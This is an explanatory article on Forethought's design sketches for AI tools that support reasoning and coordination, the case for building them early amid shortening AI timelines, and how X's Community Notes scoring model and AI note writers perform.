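# Forethought's Design Sketches for AI Tools That Support Reasoning and Coordination

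## What are Forethought's design sketches?

Forethought's design sketches are a series of short articles about AI tools that could help people reason better and work together. Each sketch describes what a user of one tool would see, how the software might work, how close the tool is to being feasible, and where a builder could start. The series covers 21 tools, from a browser layer that marks misleading sentences to an AI auditor that checks whether a party to a deal is honoring it. Forethought published the sketches between 25 December 2025 and 5 April 2026. The authors did not build prototypes of the tools.

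Forethought is a small research nonprofit in Oxford funded by private donations. According to its *About us* page, it studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in years. One of the challenges they list is working out how AI could improve collective reasoning and coordination, and the design sketches are an attempt to address it.

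The page that introduces the series, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), states two aims: to help people imagine AI tools for reasoning and coordination, along with the world that would result from them, and to get builders started. Forethought thinks society will cope better with advanced AI if it first gets better at reasoning and coordinating. The second aim largely explains why the articles give programmers dozens of ideas for a first project but little proof that the tools work.

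### Authors and order of publication

Four people wrote the series, and only some of them work at Forethought. Owen Cotton-Barratt is a research consultant with a doctorate in mathematics who used to work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's author page *Owen Cotton-Barratt*. Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought and was a project manager at the same institute, according to Forethought's page *Rose Hadshar*. Lizka Vaintrob is also a researcher at Forethought, according to *Lizka*, her profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. She once ran the forum's non-engineering side. Oly Sourbut works for the Future of Life Foundation and earlier modelled and evaluated the risk of losing control of AI at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*,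 a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The ideas predate the sketches. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob published *AI Tools for Existential Security* in March 2025. That summer the Future of Life Foundation ran a twelve-week programme for people who wanted to build such tools, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. The foundation had advertised the programme in *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, and two of the sketches' authors helped to run it.

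The first article in the series appeared on 25 December 2025 and covered collective epistemics, which is how a society shares information, checks it and decides what to trust. Sourbut, Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob wrote it, according to Forethought's *Oly Sourbut*, and Hadshar joined them as an author on everything that followed. The article on "angels-on-the-shoulder", Forethought's name for personal tools that help people decide well, appeared on 29 January 2026. The introductory page followed on 5 February, the article on strategic awareness (knowing what is happening and what may happen next) on 10 February, and the one on "defense-favoured" coordination on 5 April. Only the first article dates from 2025, though people often give that year for the whole series.

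The introductory page came out third, when half of the articles it announced did not yet exist, so a few of its names and groupings differ from the final ones.

Forethought also posted each article to the Effective Altruism Forum, on 6, 9 and 11 February and 6 April. The first, the Christmas article, appeared there six weeks after its original publication. Some forum readers liked the ideas but doubted that people would bother to open a stand-alone app for them.

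### Language models, tokens, agents and calibration

Nearly all of the tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, compare a claim with its source or draft a reply, so one technology can serve 21 quite different designs. Most of the sketches add scaffolding, which is ordinary software that breaks a job into steps, passes each step to a model and combines the results.

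Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word, and AI companies charge by the token. Several of the tools would have to process everything a person reads, so the cost could add up. The first article, Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics* (2025), estimates the cost of checking a single tweet. It guesses that a model would need about 1,000 tokens to decide whether the tweet calls for a correcting note, work out what the note should cover and write it. With high-quality models at late-2025 prices, that comes to between one and ten cents, which is a lot for one reader but almost nothing per reader if thousands see the result. The article considers 100 tokens probably too low and 10,000 probably too high, but even 10,000 tokens would cost no more than a dollar at the same prices.

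An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or sending an email, and the software carries it out and gives the model the result. The model then chooses the next action, until the job is finished. Some of the sketches need agents that act for a particular person or group, for example by bargaining over a contract. Forethought calls these agents AI delegates, and the person or group a delegate acts for is its principal.

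Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

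This is why forecasting researchers grade predictions with what they call proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for being informative as well as honest. The best known is the Brier score. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the score is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't, and lower is better. Suppose the forecaster really believes the chance is q. The score to expect is then

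q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21. One who believes 70% but says 100%, to sound impressive, can expect 0.30. Exaggeration costs points, and so does false modesty. The authors want to use rules of this kind to test AI systems, and they want tools that give the public calibrated forecasts on request. In Forethought's *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026) they concede that the calibration of language models was still inconsistent when they wrote.

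### What a sketch contains

Most of the sketches follow the same order. They begin with a few lines on the present problem, then describe the design as the user would experience it, usually with a hand-drawn picture of the screen. A passage headed "under the hood" explains how the tool would probably work. The authors then assess feasibility and suggest starting points.

The "guardian angel" from Forethought's *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026) is a typical example. When a user is about to do something rash, it shows a short warning with buttons to rewrite, wait or ask a colleague. Classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) detect legal, financial or personal pitfalls and signs of tiredness or hurry, and the system scales its response from nothing to an explicit warning. The authors think no part of this is obviously infeasible but that the whole would be a major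 software project, so they suggest starting with a Gmail or Outlook plug-in that catches heated emails.

Forethought considers some of the tools much more feasible than others. It calls a tool that scores public figures on their past statements more or less feasible with the technology of late 2025. The coordination article, which Forethought also sent out as a newsletter titled *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, ranks six tools roughly by how achievable they are, with confidential monitoring of agreements last. The suggested starting points range from projects that would take a hobbyist a few evenings to buying an arbitration firm.

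Some of these verdicts will also go out of date sooner than others. Forethought judged feasibility against the models of late 2025 and early 2026, and expected the technical obstacles to several tools to shrink within a few years, so the judgement that models are not reliable enough will not hold for long. All four articles also raise social obstacles, such as that people may not trust a tool or that platforms will resist it, and these could remain however good the models get.

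### How firmly the authors hold their designs

Forethought isn't firmly committed to the details of these designs. When it shared two of the articles on the forum, it called the designs "(overly-)specific". The detail is deliberate, because a concrete picture is easier to discuss and build from than a general hope, but Forethought doesn't expect anybody to build exactly these things. On the introductory page, it calls the designs early sketches and says that the technologies that turn out to make most sense could look quite different.

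Forethought labels the angels article a "rough research note" and says that it is "less confident in its methods and conclusions". The other three articles have no such label, but their authors also hedge. In the first, which proposes annotating the entire internet, they claim only that the five tools "could at least conceivably help" to reward honesty.

A more basic doubt about the personal tools is whether anyone needs to build them separately. Ordinary chatbots already give advice, explain topics and help people think through decisions. Forethought lists reasons why a dedicated tool might do better, such as a purpose-built interface or training on the methods of expert coaches. The last item on the list is "Nothing", meaning that dedicated tools may not be better, in which case it would make sense to persuade chatbot companies to improve their own products. Forethought takes no strong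 position on whether dedicated tools will be better.

They are also unsure how much good some of the tools would do. They call the strategic-awareness tools double-edged, and their best guess, which they consider worth revisiting, is that the overall effect would be positive. In the first article they chose to write about the benefits and promised to return to the risks. On 12 April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar published *AI impacts on epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*. The authors disclose that they experimented with help from AI while preparing the series.

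### The 21 technologies

The table uses the names and groups the authors had settled on by April 2026. It lists the six coordination tools in the authors' order, with the most achievable first.

| Cluster | Technology | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Community notes for everything | Add short, widely acceptable context to misleading content anywhere online |
| | Rhetoric highlighting | Flag sentences that persuade but mislead, or that misreport a source |
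| | Reliability tracking | Rate public figures and organisations on their past statements |
| | Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| | Provenance tracing | Show the chain of sources behind a claim and how solid each link is |
| Angels-on-the-shoulder | Aligned recommender systems | Choose content that users will still be glad to have seen weeks later |
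| | Personalised learning systems | Fit a course of study to a person's gaps and routines |
| | Deep briefing | Summarise the facts and trade-offs behind a decision |
| | Reflection scaffolding | Help people think through hard situations by asking questions |
| | Guardian angels | Warn people who are about to do something they may regret |
| Strategic awareness | Ambient superforecasting | Answer questions about the future with probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters |
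| | Scenario planning on tap | Simulate how a situation might unfold under different choices |
| | Automated OSINT | Work out what powerful actors are doing, and why, mainly from public information (OSINT is short for open-source intelligence) |
| Defense-favoured coordination | Fast facilitation | Interview the members of a group, map their disagreements and propose next steps |
| | Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain for each side through a neutral mediator |
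| | Arbitrarily easy arbitration | Settle disputes quickly and cheaply with a neutral AI adjudicator |
| | Background networking | Find people who would gain from knowing each other |
| | Structured transparency for democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records without exposing the records |
| | Confidential monitoring and verification | Check that a party is keeping to a deal without revealing its secrets |
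| Cutting across coordination | AI delegates and preference elicitation | Learn what a person or group wants and act for them |
| | Charter tech | Predict how charters, voting rules and treaties will work in practice |

The introductory page lists 19 technologies. In February, Forethought listed five clusters, two of which covered coordination. One contained facilitation, negotiation and a "magic network" for introducing people. The other, called "assurance and privacy", contained arbitration, confidential monitoring and structured transparency. The forum's copy of *Design sketches for a more sensible world* already has all six under one heading. By April, Forethought had kept that merger, renamed the magic network "background networking" and added the two technologies at the bottom of the table. Forethought had called the clusters loose from the beginning, and the merger makes sense because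 a deal that nobody can check or enforce is often not worth making.

Forethought added "defense-favoured" to the name because groups can also coordinate to fix prices or plot a coup. It is wary of speeding up coordination technology in general, and wants builders to choose the versions that protect people from abuse more than they help abusers.

The two late additions, AI delegates and charter tech, differ from the other tools. AI delegates are a shared component, since automated negotiation depends on software that models what its principal wants, and facilitation and networking would benefit from it. Charter tech concerns the rules for later coordination, such as how a board votes or who can amend a treaty. The authors acknowledge that it is in some sense a tool for understanding, like those in the first article, but group it with coordination because people would use it there.

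## Why build these tools before AI becomes more powerful?

Forethought expects people to need these tools most while AI is changing fastest, and worries that without a push the tools will arrive too late. It makes this case in two papers. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob argue that people can get useful AI tools built sooner and that many more people should try. *The first type of transformative AI?*, published on 18 December 2025, a week before the first design sketch, is about which of AI's big effects on the world will come first.

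### Bringing useful tools forward

The March paper is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of another catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob think rapid AI progress is the biggest source of that risk today, but that some uses of AI would reduce it. Forecasting and fact-checking systems could help people anticipate dangers. Software that negotiates treaties or checks compliance with them could help people act together. Other systems would tackle a particular danger directly, for example by automating AI safety research or detecting a new pandemic early. The design sketches cover tools for understanding and coordination, but not the systems aimed at particular dangers.

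The next step in the argument is that people can change when a tool arrives, though not by much. If a product is obviously profitable or fashionable, somebody will build it soon anyway, and extra effort might bring it forward by a few weeks or months. If it is hard to imagine, or its users have little money, extra effort could bring it forward by many months or even years.

A few months could matter a lot. While AI is improving quickly, a tool that lags months behind the best models may be far worse than one that keeps up. A small speed-up can also change which of two abilities arrives first. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus is due in June, and AI that can spot an outbreak early is due in September. Speeding up the second by four months means the defence arrives a month before the threat. In *Project ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden hoped that AI would help answer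 the hard questions it raises, but saw no guarantee that the help would come before the problems, and so wanted people to speed up the helpful abilities.

Finally, builders usually don't need anyone's permission. A single team can speed up a technology by starting work on it, while delaying one takes agreement from nearly everyone who could build it, because if one company holds back, another can step in. Speeding up a technology also makes fewer enemies, since most people are happy to get a good tool sooner. In a podcast interview about the paper, Vaintrob compared the two approaches to climate policy, where governments can support clean energy or tax pollution, and thought both had a role.

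Vaintrob also pointed out a danger in acting alone, known as the unilateralist's curse. If any of a hundred teams can release a tool, the team that most overestimates its benefits effectively decides for everyone. This matters for coordination tools, which could also help a clique hold on to power.

Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. A related slogan is "def/acc", for defensive acceleration. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that the idea can be applied to AI by speeding things up or slowing them down, and by targeting either applications or the underlying methods, for instance by favouring kinds of AI whose workings people can inspect. The sketches are an attempt to speed up applications. The paper sees merit in the other approaches too, but rates slowing down risky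 AI as less promising and less neglected.

Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob recommended that around 30% of people working on existential risk focus on this work immediately, and thought the share could reasonably exceed half later. They gave no calculation for the 30%. Vaintrob called it a loose number and guessed that reaching it would require at least five times as many people as were then doing such work.

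### Four ways to speed up a tool

One way to speed up the development of these tools is to supply data, because models improve fastest at tasks for which developers have good examples and a reliable way to grade the results. Records of past mistakes, for example, could be used to develop AI that helps people avoid bad decisions. Improving forecasts requires dated questions about events that aren't in the model's training data. Vaintrob suggested using obscure developments in a tiny city, because major world events are too closely connected to everything else a model has learned. A public benchmark can also give other developers a target, and so have more effect than anything its creators could build.

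Builders can also get more out of an existing model by writing better instructions, wrapping it in scaffolding or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised examples. Vaintrob recalled research from late 2023 by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, which found that such improvements could help as much as training the base model with 5 to 30 times the computing power. The next generation of models may wipe out the gain. The authors accept this, but think a temporary gain is worth having if it comes at a critical time, or if the better tool produces data that helps build its successor.

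As AI takes over research, progress in a field will depend less on how many scientists choose to work in it and more on how much computing power it gets. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. It would therefore help to persuade AI companies and governments in advance to devote some of their computing power to building them.

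The last option is to work on adoption. An official may be unable to use an AI tool that doesn't meet the office's privacy rules, however capable its model is. A more secure version, a simpler interface or a trusted brand could help. A funder could also promise to pay for a fact-checker if enough people use it. Vaintrob worried about adoption throughout the interview. When the interviewer asked what people would one day wish they had started sooner, Vaintrob named the slow work of building interest and changing institutions.

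The choice among these depends on what is holding a tool back and when people will need it. A prize for a better benchmark could produce results within months, but changing how a ministry works would probably take longer.

### Which change will come first?

The December paper compares three ways the coming years could go, using the terms "AGI" and "intelligence explosion". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. An intelligence explosion would happen if AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement sped up the next.

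In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Superintelligent AI then arrives in a world much like today's, with the same institutions. Forethought thinks people who knew this was coming should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown, but could leave most other problems until later.

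In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents take on bigger and bigger tasks in many industries before any explosion starts. Society gets richer and learns by trial and error how to handle the agents. But many people lose their jobs, and governments may struggle to keep up. In this scenario, Forethought would want laws for AI agents and efforts to stop power from concentrating in a few hands.

On the path Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it changes much else. It acts as infrastructure in the background of platforms people already use. By the time AGI arrives, people who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreements that are impossible now may become possible. The same systems could also mislead people on a huge scale.

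The order in which AI brings changes matters because each change affects who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have when the next one comes. For example, a treaty to slow down AI might be hopeless with today's institutions but feasible once governments have AI that can check compliance without exposing secrets. Forethought suggests that people could try to change the order by speeding up tools for reasoning and coordination that contribute little to superintelligence. They could also try to make the early changes go better, whatever the order.

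Forethought suspects that early changes are easier to influence than later ones. Only people working before a change can prepare for it. Later changes can wait for later people, who will probably be more numerous and may have vast amounts of AI labour, enough to do far more work on the same questions than people can do today. Near events are also easier to predict than distant ones. These reasons are plausible, but they don't mean people should always work on whatever comes first, because small changes tend to come before large ones and some large ones need years of preparation. Forethought concedes both points, and says it is more confident that the order matters than it is about what the order will be.

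### Won't companies build the tools anyway?

If a tool is valuable, one might expect a company to sell it. A charity that builds it first may only displace an investor, who then puts the money into something else.

Design Sketches agrees that this shrinks the difference anyone can make, but replies that markets take perhaps a year or two to respond and neglect some things altogether. Nobody profits much from a public that is harder to fool, and government officials don't spend much on software. Vaintrob added that models can often do a task months before anyone turns them into a usable product, because there are more opportunities than people to pursue them. That described early 2025, and the argument has since weakened for anything a chatbot company might want to add to its product. It still looks good for tools that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them.

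A related worry is that the next general model will do everything the specialised tool did. Older translation software, for example, became obsolete when deep learning arrived. Vaintrob compared some current work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way. Forethought suggests aiming for gains that come soon, or making things that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets.

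Automation makes it harder to judge whether to build these tools now. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought observes that model quality used to be the main obstacle, but that many useful tools could probably now work with existing models if someone put in the effort to develop them. That is encouraging for anyone building today, but if AI soon makes development cheap, others will be able to copy their software for very little. Data, trust and relationships with users should keep their value for longer than code.

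### Does this speed up AI in general?

Some people think having more time before very powerful AI arrives matters most. They are suspicious of any work that speeds up AI, even when the product is useful.

In the appendices, Forethought says that whether building a tool would speed up AI progress depends on the tool. Negotiation software is peripheral to the main line of AI progress. It might speed AI up by adding to the hype and attracting investment, but it would also slow AI down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Automated research is different, since methods that speed up safety research may also speed up research on making AI more capable. In that case, Forethought would weigh the time lost to faster AI progress against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

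This is a good answer for most of the 21 sketches. A browser tool that flags misleading sentences won't bring superintelligence closer. The answer is weaker for the systems in the March paper that target specific dangers, above all automated safety research. Forethought can't offer a general verdict on those systems because people disagree about how bad it is to lose a few months.

### What if powerful AI arrives first?

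A more serious objection is that the tools may not spread in time if AI that can outdo all human researchers is only a year or two away.

In December 2025, Forethought argued that technologies rarely jump straight from modest to overwhelming, so AI would probably transform some things before AGI. It also argued that people can take up technology quickly, noting in the newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, that about a billion people were using chatbots every week only three years after ChatGPT's launch. Some tools don't need many direct users, since a newspaper can print an AI forecast just as it prints a weather forecast based on satellite data. Others can be built into products people already have, as spam filters were.

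Forecasters' timelines have since become much shorter. On 5 November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than use the best humans in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

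These forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but they are too uncertain to rely on completely. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, and outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

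Others drew different conclusions from the same report. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. His post is the closest thing to an update from Forethought, which published the sketches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is also more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

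If the AI Futures Project is right, there are less than 13 months left, counting from early December 2026 to the end of 2027. Each month of speed-up is then worth more, because AI changes more in a month. But a tool that needs years to earn the public's trust, or the cooperation of reluctant platforms, will probably miss the period for which Forethought wants it. A tool for a few dozen officials or AI company executives could still be ready in time, and so could one that a chatbot company adds to its existing product. Quick improvements to current models look more worthwhile, since it matters less that they will be obsolete in a year. Persuading AI companies to reserve computing power also looks more worthwhile, because a company with automated researchers could build many of these tools itself if its leaders wanted to.

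A short window also favours work that the sketches leave out. For the silent path, Forethought advised preparing for automated safety research and a coordinated slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also want a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Tools for negotiating and verifying such an agreement would be very valuable, and if the pause succeeded, it would leave more time to build the other tools. But the negotiation and verification tools would have to be ready almost immediately, and Forethought ranks confidential verification last for feasibility.

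None of this means that everyone should plan only for 2027. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing how likely each timeline is against how much good one could do if it came true. Take two tools, with invented numbers. A quick one does 4 units of good whenever powerful AI arrives. A slow one does 10 if there is plenty of time but only 1 if there isn't. If p is the chance of a short window, the slow tool's expected value is

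p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 9p.

At even odds that is 5.5, so the slow tool is the better choice until p passes two-thirds. With these numbers, someone who shares Mowshowitz's view should still build the slow tool, while someone at the confident end of the AI Futures Project's view should switch to the quick one. Mowshowitz would want both, since he thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if things take longer.

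## How would the tools check what people read?

Three of the five tools in Forethought's first article would check a text as someone reads it. Community notes for everything would counter falsehoods that go viral. Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that mislead without being false, along with citations that don't support what the writer says. Provenance tracing would trace claims whose origin nobody can see. Community notes for everything is by far the closest to existing, because X (formerly Twitter) already runs a version of it on its own posts and has let AI write some of the notes since September 2025.

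### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers on X write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and most notes are never shown publicly.

Counting votes wouldn't achieve this. Birdwatch, as Twitter first called the system, originally required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded people could push through any note they wanted. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the statistical model that replaced this rule in *Birdwatch*. X still uses a more elaborate version of the model.

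The model tries to explain every rating as the sum of four parts. Its prediction for how user u will rate note n is

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The first part, μ, is the general tendency of raters to say "helpful", and iᵤ is how generous this particular rater is. The product at the end covers politics, or whatever else divides the raters: fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant, and either can be positive or negative. If they have the same sign, the model expects a better rating. What remains is iₙ, the appeal of the note that neither generosity nor viewpoint can explain. This is the note's score.

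The ratings form a huge, mostly empty table (a matrix) with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A computer uses a method called matrix factorisation to search for the numbers that best reproduce these ratings. The viewpoints emerge from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone labelling raters as left or right, and in practice they line up closely with political ideology.

Suppose μ and iᵤ add up to 0.5 for everyone, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety people from the first camp call a note helpful and ten from the second call it unhelpful, so the note has 90% approval, which is enough under the old rule. But the model can fit all hundred ratings by giving the note a slant of 0.5, which predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The note's score is zero because the slant already accounts for every rating.

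If both camps call another note helpful, a slant can't explain their ratings, because any slant that raises the prediction for one camp lowers it for the other. The model gives the note a score of 0.5 instead. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed notes that scored at least 0.40 and labelled those at −0.08 or below "not helpful". Notes in between needed more ratings.

Real ratings are messier, and many combinations of numbers fit them about equally well. The model therefore penalises large numbers, and it penalises large scores five times as heavily as large slants and viewpoints. As a result, a note gets a high score only when slants and viewpoints can't explain its ratings well. Notes with few ratings also get scores close to zero, because a handful of ratings can't outweigh the penalty.

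The model seems to work better than voting. In a survey experiment that Wojcik and colleagues ran in December 2021, Twitter users who saw a misleading tweet with a note picked by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than users who saw it alone. For notes picked by the old rule, the difference was 22%. Republicans in particular found the model's choices more helpful. Later research on real posts is also encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found reposts fell 46% after a post got a note, and another that judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate.

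But requiring consensus keeps a true note hidden when one camp refuses to accept it. According to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026), the watchdog NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it identified on X about the November 2026 US elections. Disagreement among raters may not explain every case, since some posts may have had no proposed note, or one that hardly anyone rated.

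### AI joins the volunteers

A note does the most good before a post has spread, but volunteers are often too slow. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed that both people and AI write notes, but only people rate them. The group included X employees, and X put the plan into practice within months.

AI soon came to write about half of the visible Community Notes on X. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight bots wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day. One of them, Zesty Walnut Grackle, was already the platform's most prolific contributor, according to Mantzarlis (2025) in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8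 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own AI writer alone produced 52%.

The totals make it look easier than it is to tell whether AI writes better notes than volunteers. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote in the first seven months. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it on X for three months to compare its 1,614 notes with the 1,332 that volunteers wrote on the same posts.

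| Study | Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

AI does better in the first two comparisons and worse in the third, but neither result should be taken at face value. The first two compare AI and human notes on different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while volunteers write about anything, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. Some human notes also defend a post as accurate, which AI writers can't do. X also limits how many notes a bot may submit according to its success rate, counting rejected notes against it. A bot with a 10% rate may submit 50 notes a day and one with a 20%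 rate may submit 500, so bad bots contribute little to the total. X sets no such quota for volunteers based on how well they write.

Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. Their AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. Earlier notes collect more ratings (a median of 51 against 22 here), and the scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

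To get around this, Li and Bakker first looked at 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful"), raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, and faster on the right. When raters are sorted into three groups, it is also about 10 points among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker describe the advantage as holding across the political spectrum, which is technically right but obscures how small it is on the right.

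They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored 0.21 against 0.18 for the volunteers' notes, but the difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant. This is the fairest of the comparisons, and it suggests that raters find AI notes at least as good as an average volunteer's. The test used small, cheap models.

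AI has sped up the writing of Community Notes more than the rating. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, X's own AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note. But R Street Institute found that once a note existed, raters took a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, by which time a false post can have done most of its damage.

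### What the AI notes get wrong

The most common complaint is that a note wasn't needed. In Li and Bakker's data, it appeared in 36.6% of the less favourable ratings for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer tended to take posts literally and correct jokes, satire and opinions. The R Street Institute found that other bots did the same. One gave the precise source of a viral clip, although nobody had mistaken the clip for news.

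Some AI notes are wrong. One bot described an event of September 2025 as taking place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, apparently without accounting for his second term. Raters kept that note off the site, but withholding approval doesn't always stop a false claim from spreading. In October 2025, a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people who could see the draft shared screenshots, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a tweet that was later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself.

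Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers rate an AI draft and suggest changes, after which an AI model revises it. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes and found that the revisions improved them. Yet only 1.8% became visible, far below the rate for notes written by AI or people alone. The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. Half of these notes had five ratings or fewer, and most people who rated a first version never came back for the second. The notes still had some use, because about three-quarters of the posts they covered had no other proposed note.

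Having so few writers is also risky because X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, as DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. The company now largely determines which posts get a proposed note and how that note frames the issue, although its notes must still get past the same raters as everyone else's. The original appeal of Community Notes was that these choices didn't depend on the company.

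### What if software predicts the ratings?

Rating notes takes far more resources than the AI's share of the work, which Forethought estimates costs one to ten cents. R Street Institute calculated that X needed 304 ratings for each AI note it ended up showing, including ratings of notes that failed. At the institute's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is 7.6 hours of volunteer time. Each human-written note needs 908 ratings, or nearly 23 hours.

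This is why Forethought wants software to do some of the judging. In its sketch, a reader who comes to a doubtful claim anywhere on the web would see a small card with the missing context and a link to a longer report. A classifier would predict whether readers with different views would find the card helpful. If the prediction were favorable enough, the card would appear immediately, and readers' actual reactions would later confirm or overturn the prediction. The prediction would depend on where the text appears, because different sites have different readers.

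Li and colleagues describe one way to make such a prediction. A model trained on past ratings simulates how various kinds of people would rate a new note, and the formula above turns these simulated ratings into an expected score. In principle, this replaces hours of volunteer work with a second or two of computing.

X already uses classifiers, but only to decide which notes are worth the raters' time. A small neural network predicts which posts could get a successful note, based on factors such as the author's history and how fast the post is spreading. Two versions of X's Grok model then research the post and draft up to three notes each. Other models discard drafts that look unhelpful, repeat recent mistakes or cite a source that doesn't match the picture in the post. Once a note has three ratings, another classifier checks every minute whether the note is likely to fail and deletes it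 if so. X's AI system writes 41% of all proposed notes but uses only 22% of the ratings.

These filters are useful but nowhere near good enough to replace the raters. Of the posts for which X's writer submitted a screened note in June 2026, between 7.9% and 10.5% ended up with one that raters approved, depending on which list the post came from. If X had published every note that passed its filters, roughly nine in ten would have lacked the endorsement of any broad group of people. Many of those might have been fine, since a lot of notes fail only because too few people rate them. R Street Institute found that raters approved 88.8% of AI notes that got a verdict. But those notes aren't a random sample, so that figure probably overstates the quality of the rest.

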